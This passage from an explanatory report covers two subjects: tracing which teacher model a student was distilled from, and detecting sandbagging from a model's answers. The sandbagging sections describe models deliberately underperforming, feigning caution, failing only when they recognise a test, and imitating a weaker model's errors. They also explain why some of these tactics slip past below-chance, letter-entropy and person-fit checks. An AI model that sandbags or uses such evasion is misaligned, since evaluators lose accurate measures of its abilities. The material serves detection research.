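An obvious way to look for the teacher is to take text from each candidate and see which text the student gives the highest probability. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the student gives each token. A lower loss means a better fit. But some candidates write more predictable text than others, and almost any model fits predictable text well, so the candidate with the lowest loss may not be the teacher.

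Rawat and colleagues showed that this can fail badly. They trained 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved at maths. They then tested whether each method could pick a student's true teacher from four candidates. The table shows how many students each method matched to the right teacher.

| Method | Teacher: Llama 3.3 70B (7 students) | Teacher: Qwen3-8B (6 students) | Teacher: GPT-OSS-120B (6 students) |
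|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Student's loss | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in loss since an earlier version | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Picking at random would identify about five of the 19 teachers. The student's loss identified only two, so it was actively misleading.

### Comparing the student with an earlier version

The successful method uses an earlier version of the student as a baseline, ideally one that had not yet learned from any of the candidates. For each candidate's text:

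score = earlier version's loss − student's loss

A high score means the student has become much better at predicting that candidate's text. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and the student learned from B.

| Candidate | Student's loss | Earlier version's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.08 |

The student improved most on B's text, which suggests that B was its teacher. The typical probability it assigns to a token in that text is about 0.41, up from about 0.30 in the earlier version. The student's loss is lowest on A's text, but the earlier version's loss on it was nearly as low, so the student can't have learned much from A.

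The choice of which earlier version of the student to use as a baseline affects whether the method works. Rawat and colleagues tried several baselines for a Llama student trained to follow instructions. When the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, the method worked with baselines that had also been trained to follow instructions but failed with those that hadn't.

An outside investigator rarely knows which prompts the developer sent to the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore sent public prompts to each candidate and scored the replies. When students had been trained on one set of maths prompts, this method could still identify their teachers using a different set, or even programming prompts.

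The method was less accurate when the teacher had followed unusual instructions. When the researchers had Llama write its training replies in a special format, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. They then showed each candidate a few of the student's replies before asking for new ones, so that the candidates would write in a style closer to the student's. With this change, the method identified Llama as the teacher of three of the four.

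### Deciding that no listed teacher fits

Because the true teacher may not be among the candidates, Rawat and colleagues also look at the margin between the two highest average scores. In the example, B leads C by 0.22. Without B on the list, C would lead A by only 0.03. With a threshold between 0.03 and 0.22, the method would accept B if it were listed and otherwise accept no candidate.

The researchers fitted the threshold on students with known teachers. They then tested whether the margin was significantly above it, correcting for having picked the best of several candidates. They reported a teacher only if the result was significant on two sets of prompts and the same candidate won both times.

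They checked the procedure by removing each student's true teacher from the list, so any teacher it reported would be a false detection. One version of the check excluded the type of student being tested from the data used to fit the threshold, and the other excluded the teacher.

| True teacher | Detected when listed | False detections, new student | False detections, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
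| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The procedure is much less reliable for teachers unlike those used to set the threshold. GPT-OSS and Qwen write out long reasoning, which leaves a strong signal in their students. Llama doesn't write such long reasoning, and its margins were usually too small to pass the threshold.

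Rawat and colleagues also tested attribution separately. They named the teacher in advance and counted how often it scored highest. If the four candidates were ranked at random, it would score highest on a quarter of the prompts. The true teacher did so significantly more often for all 19 students. However, this rules out only a random ranking. A candidate could also score highest consistently if later training of any kind had made its style easier to predict.

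### Public models with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues' method also worked on models that other developers had trained. DeepSeek distilled six public models from its reasoning model R1, and another group trained a seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's replies. The method ranked R1 first among ten candidate teachers for all seven.

It did so only when it had R1's written reasoning. With R1's final answers alone, it identified none of the seven. This seriously limits its use on commercial teachers, which often show users only a summary of their reasoning or none.

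Deciding whether the true teacher was on the list at all was harder. The threshold from the controlled students was correct in only 15 of 28 cases, about chance. After the researchers refitted it on the other public students, the full procedure detected R1 for six of the seven and made no false detections when R1 was missing from the list.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer.

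The clearest result was for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. With the preview version from November 2024 as the baseline, R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts by a wide margin. R1 came out in January 2025, between the two versions, so Alibaba could have trained QwQ-32B on its text. But Alibaba could instead have used text from another model that had learned from R1, and the two cases would be hard to tell apart with this method.

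The highest-ranked candidate teachers for R1 itself included OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. The baseline was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller model without instruction training. This kind of baseline failed in the Llama experiment.

A second clue came from o1's frequent use of unusual characters. The researchers made two versions of o1's replies, one with the original characters and one with each unusual character replaced by a code. A student that has learned o1's habits should show a greater improvement in fit on the original version. The table shows the difference in loss between the two versions, after subtracting the baseline model's loss.

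| Model tested | Difference in loss |
|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1 | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Nine models with no expected link to o1 | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-2 XL as baseline | 0.831 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B as baseline | 0.321 |

R1's figure is more than twelve times that of any student known to have learned from o1. R1 may have had much heavier exposure to o1's text, but an unsuitable baseline could also have inflated the figure. Changing the baseline for GPT-OSS-120B cut its figure by more than half.

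GPT-OSS is the weakest case. OpenAI has published no close predecessor to serve as a baseline, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a far older model. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, while o1 ranked low. However, OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning, which lowers its score, and R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1. The ranking therefore can't show the direction of any influence.

Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so independent replication would be especially useful for the R1 results.

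### Traces in grammar

Other methods search for the teacher's style in the student's writing, which requires only text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on text from five candidate teachers. Overall similarity between the student's and teacher's replies was almost useless for identifying the teacher. The probability that each teacher assigned to the student's text was also unreliable.

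Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and recorded which common four-word patterns appeared. A simple classifier trained on the teachers' patterns identified a student's teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. On general instructions, sequences of actual words worked slightly better than grammatical patterns.

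*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCOUT, a method that corrects for teachers with a generic style. It measures how far the student's grammar is from each candidate teacher's, then compares that distance with the other candidates' average distance from the same teacher. Suppose a student is 0.30 from A and 0.35 from B, while the other candidates are on average 0.28 from A and 0.45 from B. The student is nearer to A, but it is unusually close only to B. SCOUT also divides the result of each comparison by how much distances to that candidate normally vary.

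This correction serves a similar purpose to the earlier version in Rawat and colleagues' method, but investigators can use it when no earlier version is available. Jang and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve public models that developers made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1.

| Prompts | Likelihood, baseline from before distillation | Likelihood, baseline from after distillation | SCOUT |
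|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (OpenMathInstruct) | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Maths (s1) | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Conversation (OASST1) | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Conversation (Dolly) | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The second column shows the results when the investigator unknowingly picks a baseline that has already learned from the teacher. The method then misses most of the change, because it happened before the baseline. The likelihood method also did badly on conversation prompts, even with a suitable baseline. This may be because these students were trained on maths, since the method can work on conversation when the student's training consisted of conversation.

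SCOUT's perfect score is limited evidence because all twelve models descend from the same teacher through the same two parents. In a separate experiment with three teachers, it detected 18 of 19 maths students and 15 of 19 conversation students, and made no false detections when the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates. Its accuracy fell sharply when the list included close relatives of the teacher. Jang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify, so a negative result doesn't show that a developer never used a model's outputs.

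Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, used likelihood differently. For each of three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), they trained a separate add-on to a language model to predict that family's text better. They tested six students with known teachers, and for each student, the add-on for the teacher's family was the best fit for between 63% and 94% of the replies.

They then applied the add-ons to commercial models with no reported teacher. Claude was the closest family for 94% of replies from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85% from both Kimi-K2.6 and GLM 5.2, while GPT was closest for 91% of replies from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The comparison covered only three families, and resemblance to one of them doesn't establish that a developer trained on its outputs.

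### When the student's weights are public

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, studied image models whose weights anyone can download. The investigator must also be able to query each candidate teacher, but doesn't need the training data or the teacher's weights.

For models that classify photographs, the method uses the student's weights to create artificial images that the student classifies confidently. It gives these images to every candidate teacher and picks the candidate whose output probabilities most resemble the student's. For models that generate pictures, it sends an empty prompt and compares the resulting pictures. The table shows how often each approach picked the right teacher, averaged over tests with different numbers of images.

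| Task | Candidates | Best alternative | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 52% | 83% |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 3 | 39% | 67% |
| Generating images from text | 3 | 80% | 96% |

The paper's reported improvements of 59.6%, 71.2% and 20.0% are relative to the best alternative, not percentage points. The method became unreliable when the student learned more from the correct labels than from the teacher. In that case, an unrelated model with the student's design could resemble the student as closely as the teacher did.

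### Signatures planted in the teacher's text

A developer can also check whether a suspect model has learned a signature planted in the teacher's replies. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on a known technique in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red halves. The division changes with the two preceding tokens, so readers are unlikely to notice a pattern. The teacher chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on its replies may learn to do the same.

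The simplest version gives every green token the same boost, however badly it fits the sentence. Xu and colleagues use a second model as a stand-in for the unknown student and concentrate the boost on tokens that it considers likely. If q is the probability that the stand-in gives to a token, and L is the total probability it gives to all green tokens, then:

boost for a green token = q(1 − L)

boost for a red token = −qL

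If L is 0.6, a green token with probability 0.3 gets a boost of 0.12, while one with probability 0.001 gets only 0.0004. The teacher is therefore unlikely to write an odd word just because it is green.

To test a suspect, the developer gives it n pieces of text and records the share g of next tokens that are green. A model that has never learned from the marked text should choose green half the time on average. The probability of a share at least as high as g is then at most:

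p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

If 53% of tokens are green, the limit is about one in six with 1,000 pieces of text, but about one in 66 million with 10,000. A small bias can therefore become strong evidence if the developer can query the suspect model often enough.

The main advantage of a watermark over natural traces is that the developer knows the chance rate of a match in advance, because the key is random. The developer therefore doesn't need to estimate how similar unrelated models are or find an earlier version of the suspect. But a positive result shows only that the suspect learned from marked text, which could have come from the web or from another student model.

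The signature also makes the teacher less accurate, and stronger signatures, which are easier to detect, reduce accuracy more. On school maths problems, at the same level of teacher accuracy, Xu and colleagues' method gave a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the simple version. A developer could mark only the replies to suspicious customers, but the evidence weakens as the marked share of the student's training data falls.

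Other planted signals can also survive distillation. *TextSeal* (2026) tested three kinds on reasoning text, and all three could be detected in the student. But Rawat and colleagues note that later training can often weaken or remove such signals.

### What a test based on mistakes would need

A test based on mistakes would look for a natural trace, so it would need its own estimate of what the results would be without copying. The investigator would first find errors that the candidate teacher makes repeatedly but unrelated models of similar ability rarely make. The most striking errors in one batch of replies tend to look more common than they are, so the investigator should confirm them on a fresh batch.

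The test would also need a control student, such as an earlier version of the suspect or a copy trained without the candidate's outputs. Suppose the investigator has 40 rare errors and compares how often the suspect and the control make each one. The suspect makes 25 of them more often than the control, five less often and ten equally often. If the errors are independent and training had no effect on them, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 6,000 tries.

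Training could also have made the suspect less accurate in general. To check, the investigator could repeat the comparison using rare errors from an unrelated model. If the suspect makes those errors more often too, the first result is poor evidence of distillation.

Finally, the investigator should sample many replies to each question, because sampling at temperature zero can hide inherited errors. The investigator should also record each wrong answer and where the mistake occurs. Even a large sample leaves some doubt about the control. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a false identifier, the student never wrote the identifier in 800 replies before distillation, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

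## Signs of deliberate failure in a set of answers

An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging may have only its answers to examine. Psychologists face the same problem with people who exaggerate an injury, as do exam boards with candidates whose answers don't fit their apparent ability. Several of their checks also work on AI models, with some changes.

### Scores below chance

In the mid-1970s, Pankratz, Fausti and Peed used a forced-choice test to find out whether a young patient's deafness was real, according to *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort*. The patient had repeatedly sought compensation for his disabilities, including hearing loss. In such a test, the examiner plays a sound on half the trials and asks each time whether there was one. A deaf person can only guess and will be right about half the time, while someone who hears the sounds but denies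 hearing them will be right less often.

Under the binomial distribution, someone who guesses on all 100 questions of a two-option test has a probability of about 0.002 of getting 35 or fewer right. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) describes below-chance scores as the best determinant of malingering, the clinical term for faking or exaggerating symptoms. However, *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* notes that errors in the equipment or procedure can also push a score below chance, so an examiner should check those first.

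The test rarely flags an honest person, but it misses many fakers. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) summarises laboratory studies in which the test caught 40% to 60% of people who had agreed to fake a problem and cleared about 95% of genuine cases. About 40% of the fakers chose wrong answers on purpose. A slightly larger group guessed how the test worked and mixed right and wrong answers, which kept their scores near chance.

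Real patients may trigger it even less often. In *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, Erdodi (2023) examined 470 patients who took two memory tests of this type. Nobody scored below chance, although some patients failed several other checks on their effort. The tests were so easy that all 40 patients with dementia scored above chance, and over 95% of those who passed every other check made no errors. Even a single error was therefore suspicious. This is why comparing a score with those of genuine patients works better than comparing it with a guesser's.

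A sandbagging model can also easily stay above chance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score would be 85% if it tried its best. To bring that down to 25%, the level of blind guessing, it would have to answer three quarters of the questions it knows incorrectly. If it failed only half of them, it would score about 45%.

The test is even weaker when questions have more options. Someone guessing on two-option questions has less than a 1% chance of getting seven wrong in a row, but with ten options it takes 44 wrong answers in a row for the chance to fall below 1%.

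### Small models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, published in April 2026, Cacioli tried the clinical method on three small language models. Each answered 2,000 ten-option questions, split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics, under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers. One instruction told the model to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. Another set of instructions included, for about a third of the questions, an order to pick the option least likely to be right.

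The table shows the range of accuracy across the four subjects. Guessing would give 10%.

| Model | Honest | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0% to 63.2% | 26.8% to 61.6% | 2.4% to 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.4% to 57.6% | 15.6% to 41.8% | 10.8% to 34.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.7% to 62.6% | 22.4% to 60.4% | 3.0% to 8.4% |

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance when the models were told to underperform. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. They could avoid right answers, though. When they had to pick the least likely option, their accuracy fell as low as 2.4%.

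The negative result is less surprising given the wording of the instruction. A much weaker model would score near chance, so a model that imitated one perfectly would not score below chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that tries to get everything wrong, but it does show that the below-chance test can miss a model that follows a more natural instruction to do badly.

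### Answers that cluster on a few letters

Llama changed its answers much more than the other two models, but largely by favouring certain letters. When told to underperform, it chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%, regardless of which letter was right. Its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E and fell by 22.7 points on those whose right answer was A.

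Psychologists look for similar signs in questionnaires. Before interpreting a personality test such as the MMPI-3, clinicians check whether the person's answers reflect the content of the questions. If someone ticks the same column all the way down, their score means very little.

For multiple-choice answers, Cacioli measured clustering with normalised entropy. If p is the share of answers that use a particular letter, then for ten options:

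normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log 10

The entropy score is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always uses the same one. A model that split its answers equally between two letters would score 0.30. Llama's score fell from 0.977 when it answered honestly to 0.793 when it was told to underperform.

The options had a fixed order in this first study, so tempting wrong answers might have been more common at E and F. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by rotating the ten options on every question by a random number of places. Llama's letter preferences hardly changed. It chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. Its accuracy after rotation was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall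 when it answered honestly.

However, the study's main planned test gave an ambiguous result. Cacioli had predicted that Llama would choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. That threshold was too demanding, because a model that ignored the questions and drew letters at random at Llama's frequencies would repeat its letter only about 31% of the time.

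Llama's choices seem to have depended mostly on position, but the same calculation suggests that content also had some influence. Llama followed an option to its new position on 19.7% of questions, compared with about 8% expected if it had picked letters at random.

A third study gives more direct evidence of this mixture. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) gave two Llama models six instructions to fail. For each instruction, Cacioli calculated the correlation between a question's difficulty, based on honest answers, and the model's success on it. A negative correlation means the model still did better on questions it found easier when honest. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

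| Instruction | Accuracy | Normalised entropy | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do badly (vague) | 29.9% | 0.922 | −0.569 |
| Underperform deliberately | 21.7% | 0.696 | −0.371 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 0.530 | −0.180 |
| Give wrong answers | 13.5% | 0.859 | −0.116 |
| Work out the right answer, then choose another | 9.9% | 0.006 | 0.069 |
| Pick the least likely option | 16.9% | 0.803 | −0.168 |

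Given the two-step instruction, Llama chose option I on 99.9% of the questions, the same letter it always gave when the prompt described the answer format but contained no question. Its accuracy was 9.9%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. An evaluator who looked only at the score would conclude that the model didn't know the answers, but the repeated letter would show that it was not responding to the questions.

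The vague instruction, by contrast, lowered accuracy by more than eight points but left the answer letters almost evenly spread, so checking only the letters would have missed it. Deliberate failure may look more like this in a larger or better trained model, since a model that picks a believable wrong answer each time shows no preference for a letter.

Answers can also cluster on one letter without any instruction to fail, as when the small model in Ali's experiment favoured "A". Cacioli checked for false alarms on only two other kinds of prompt that contained options, one of them with a nonsense question. Entropy stayed above 0.90 in both, but the false-positive rate for ordinary models is still unknown. An evaluator should therefore compare a suspicious set of letters with the same model's letters on a test it has no reason to fail.

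### Failing easy items and passing hard ones

Even if a model avoids low scores and doesn't favour certain answer letters, the questions it gets wrong can still show that it is failing deliberately. Orthey and colleagues describe an early version of this idea, in which people took a test with items ranging from very easy to nearly impossible. Honest people did worse as the items became harder, while fakers scored below chance on the easy items and moved towards chance on the hard ones.

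Person-fit statistics apply the same reasoning to any test whose items have known difficulties. In education, they help to detect cheating, and survey researchers use them to find careless respondents. The calculation starts with a model of how ability affects success. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the two-parameter logistic model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of passing an item, θ is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply P rises with ability. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, P is 88% when a is 2 but only 62% when a is 0.5. The investigator estimates a and b from the answers of many test-takers, then uses these values to estimate the suspect's ability.

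The next step is to calculate how probable the suspect's answers are at that ability. The usual measure is the log-likelihood, where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

l = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

Suppose two models have the same estimated chances of success on five items, and each passes three. The first passes the three easiest and the second passes the three hardest.

| Chance of passing | First model | Contribution to l | Second model | Contribution to l |
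|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Pass | −0.05 | Fail | −3.00 |
| 0.85 | Pass | −0.16 | Fail | −1.90 |
| 0.60 | Pass | −0.51 | Pass | −0.51 |
| 0.30 | Fail | −0.36 | Pass | −1.20 |
| 0.10 | Fail | −0.11 | Pass | −2.30 |
| Total | | −1.2 | | −8.9 |

The first pattern is over 2,000 times as likely as the second. Most of the difference comes from the two easiest items, which a model is very unlikely to fail, and the hardest one, which it is very unlikely to pass.

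Log-likelihoods from different tests aren't comparable, since longer tests produce lower totals. The l_z statistic solves this by subtracting the expected log-likelihood and dividing by the standard deviation:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

E(l) = Σ [P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P)]

Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [log(P/(1 − P))]²

In the example, the expected value is −2.23 and the variance is 1.42, so l_z is about 0.9 for the first model and −5.6 for the second. A strongly negative value means the answers fit the estimated ability poorly.

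Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that l_z has a standard deviation below 1 when the investigator estimates ability from the same answers. Fitting the estimate to the answers makes them look more ordinary than they would at the true ability. A cut-off taken from the standard normal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1, therefore flags too few people.

Snijders published a correction in 2001, for which Sinharay gives a simpler derivation. Let w be log(P/(1 − P)) for each item, P′ the rate at which P rises with ability, and I the amount of information the test gives about ability. For a long test:

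corrected variance = Var(l) − (Σ P′w)² / I

The size of the correction depends on the mix of items. If all items have the same discrimination, the mix in the example needs a correction of less than 1%. For a test with equal numbers of items at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, the corrected variance is about 14% of the original. Strong AI models pass most items on many tests, and an investigator who used the uncorrected statistic on those tests would flag almost nothing.

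### Models told to be cautious

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who also used right-and-wrong profiles to identify models, avoided this problem by setting the cut-off from data. They chose −0.87 in order to flag 10% of ordinary models. For a standard normal variable, the cut-off would be −1.28, so the spread may well have been narrower here too.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then tested the method on 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark, where a model passes by refusing. They used a system prompt to tell each model that it was under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. One version of the prompt was a plain instruction, another used a persona, and a third used an incentive. The researchers also varied which requests the instruction covered. The uniform version covered every request, the targeted version only the type of harm on which the model was weakest,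 and the triggered version only requests with a particular phrase. They call the last two selective sandbagging.

| Runs flagged | Plain | Persona | Incentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

A model that is cautious only in some categories is easy to catch because its answers contradict each other. It might refuse subtle requests in one category while complying with more obvious ones in another. A model that is equally cautious in every category produces fewer contradictions, since its answers resemble those of an honest model that refuses more often.

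Comparing a model's current ability with a record of its past ability can reveal uniform caution. The researchers re-estimated each model's ability with 40 items and looked for a change larger than the test's normal error. Uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 on the θ scale, while selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The check against past ability flagged 84% of uniform runs. Using both tests, the researchers detected 94% to 97% of the runs in each of the three groups.

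The history check works only if the earlier result was honest. A model that had always behaved cautiously in tests would show no change, and a new model has no earlier results to compare. Using two tests also gives two chances to flag an honest model, so the combined false-positive rate is at least the first test's 10%.

Even a 10% false-positive rate is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag selectively, and the person-fit test catches 90% of them. It would flag 45 sandbagging models and 95 of the other 950, so about two thirds of the flagged models would not be sandbagging. A flag can justify examining a model further, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model sandbags.

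The experiment also tested an unusual kind of sandbagging, in which the models pretended to be more cautious than they were rather than less knowledgeable, and their scores went up. A model can feign caution just by refusing, but to feign ignorance convincingly it has to choose which questions a less capable model would fail. Person-fit might catch a clumsy attempt, but the experiment doesn't show how often. The models also acted on explicit instructions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to sandbag might vary their answers in ways that are harder to catch.

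### Innocent causes of odd patterns

Models that aren't failing on purpose often have very uneven abilities. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on medical questions and estimated a separate ability for each of 11 topics. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 ranked twelfth overall but beat the top model, GPT-5, by almost one standard deviation on communication skills. It was weak on the respiratory and renal systems. If an investigator estimated a single ability across all the topics, some of the questions Kimi K2 got wrong would look suspiciously easy for it.

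Some models also did better on harder questions within the medical test. OpenAI's codex-mini passed 88.5% of the easiest group but 98.1% of the next easiest. A small coding model, codellama-7b-instruct-solidity, passed 9.6% of easy questions and 13.7% of medium ones. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in four of the 15 weakest models. They suggest that those models respond to the surface form of questions, but they have not established the cause.

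Scoring rules can produce the same effect. Luo and colleagues asked for a single letter and counted replies in the wrong format as failures. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected format can therefore fail easy questions, and its score can fall below chance. An evaluator should read some of the failed replies before suspecting deliberate failure.

It is also a mistake to judge how hard a question is for a model by how hard it is for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared 21 models with people and found that the models often had no trouble with items that people found hard, which supports estimating difficulty from models' own answers. Conversely, on the word puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words that people found easy, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92%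 of the time, although the models clearly knew these words.

Memorised questions can also make a model's answers less plausible for its estimated ability. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that test questions that had appeared on the web were easier for models and separated strong models from weak ones less well. If most models in the comparison group have seen a question, it will look easy, and a model that hasn't seen it may fail it even if it is not failing deliberately. A model that has memorised a hard question will pass it even if it would otherwise have failed.

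Errors in the answer key can also make an honest model look deceptive, because a strong model that answers a wrongly keyed item correctly will appear to have failed it on purpose. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analysed the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks, looking for items that models were more likely to get "wrong" as their ability increased. GPT-5.4, after comparing several strong models' judgements, labelled about 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as having a wrong key.

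Land and Bikel also found a model that agreed with the wrong keys far too often. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, which developers use to score other models' replies during training. It agreed with the wrong key on 78% of the mislabelled preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. Land and Bikel conclude that it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

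The hardest case is a model that really lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject. If a developer removes texts about dangerous viruses from a model's training data, the model will be good at most biology and poor at that topic, just like a model that knows the topic and hides it. This profile is unusual, so person-fit may flag both models. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a way to change the model's reason to fail without changing the knowledge the questions require.

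### Asking in exam-like and casual form

One way to detect deliberate failure is to ask every question in two forms. The first looks like part of an exam or a safety evaluation, and the second looks like a message from an ordinary user, perhaps with informal spelling and punctuation. A model that lacks the knowledge should fail both. If a model fails only when it recognises a test, it will do better on the casual form.

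The casual question usually has to be open-ended, because a list of options makes it look like a test, so the evaluator needs a reliable way to mark written answers. The evaluator should apply the same standard to both forms of the question.

The useful evidence comes from questions that the model gets right in only one form. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both a casual and an exam-like form, and gets 42 of them right in only one form. If wording made no difference, about half of those 42 would be right only in the casual form. At least 30 would be right only in the casual form by chance about once in 250 tries.

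The two forms may also differ in difficulty, since casual wording can leave out a detail or give away a hint. The evaluator should give the same pairs to other models, or to the suspect model in a setting where it has no apparent reason to fail. A gap is suspicious only if it is larger than the gap in these comparison runs. A model may also refuse the exam-like version of a dangerous question more often than the casual one. If the evaluator drops refused questions from one form only, the two scores no longer cover the same questions.

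Comparing a model's scores on formal and casual versions of the same questions can expose a model that follows a simple rule about when to fail. Current commercial models instructed to fail anything that looks like a capability test have scored far lower on the formal versions than on the casual ones. Without that instruction, they scored nearly the same on both. But the comparison will show no gap if a model fails dangerous questions however they are worded, or if it recognises the casual version as a test.

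## Asking one model to make another's mistakes

If a model could make exactly the same mistakes as a weaker model, its answers would seem to show a real lack of ability, and anyone comparing its errors with stored profiles would mistake it for the weaker model. This matters to developers, who sometimes use an older model as the reference when they test or monitor its successor.

Researchers have tested how well capable models copy a weaker system's errors when told to in a prompt. Most of this work is about simulated school pupils, which are useful for training teachers and testing tutoring software.

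### Three levels of imitation

An imitator can try to match its target's score, failed questions, or specific wrong answers. Suppose the target gets 40 of 100 four-option questions wrong. An imitator that knows all the answers can match the score by failing any 40 questions. If it picks them at random, it will fail only about 16 of the questions the target failed. If it also picks wrong options at random, only about five of its wrong answers will match the target's.

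Each level requires much more information about the target than the one before. There are about 10²⁸ possible sets of 40 failed questions out of 100, and about 10¹⁹ ways to choose the wrong answers within each set.

How closely a sandbagging model must imitate a weaker one depends on the check. A matching score is enough to mislead someone who looks only at a leaderboard. To pass a person-fit test, the model has to fail a believable set of items, but the set doesn't have to match any particular model's. To pass as a specific model, it has to fail the same items as that model, and if the investigator also compares which distractors were chosen, it has to give the same wrong answers.

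### Matching the score

Even the first level can be difficult with a vague prompt. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, the researchers told 21 models to answer exam questions as a weak student would. This typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, and GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher in that role on all four exams. The researchers included little in the prompts about what a weak student knows, to see how the models would interpret the role.

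A blunter instruction can have a larger effect, as it did when Cacioli told Llama-3-8B to underperform deliberately.

### GPT 5.4 imitating GPT-4o

In 2026, an independent researcher spent a day testing whether OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could imitate older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered four-option maths problems and short factual questions without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o was a favourable target because many of its replies are public, and newer models may have learned from some of them.

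GPT-4o got 105 of the maths problems wrong. With an ordinary prompt, GPT 5.4 gave the same wrong answer on 24 of them. When the prompt told it to consider GPT-4o's likely errors first, it matched 52 of GPT-4o's wrong answers, gaining 33 matches and losing five. If the prompt made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about twice in a million tries.

However, GPT 5.4 could have reached 52 matches without knowing anything specific about GPT-4o. A model that failed all 105 problems and chose distractors at random would match about 35 times. With distractors as uneven as in the earlier 1,000-item example, it would match about 56 times.

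The researcher therefore kept the problem and the prompt the same and changed only the name of the model to imitate. The table covers problems on which the two named models gave different answers, so a perfect imitator would have changed its answer every time.

| Imitator | Problems | Answer unchanged | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 211 | 197 | 93.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 209 | 202 | 96.6% |

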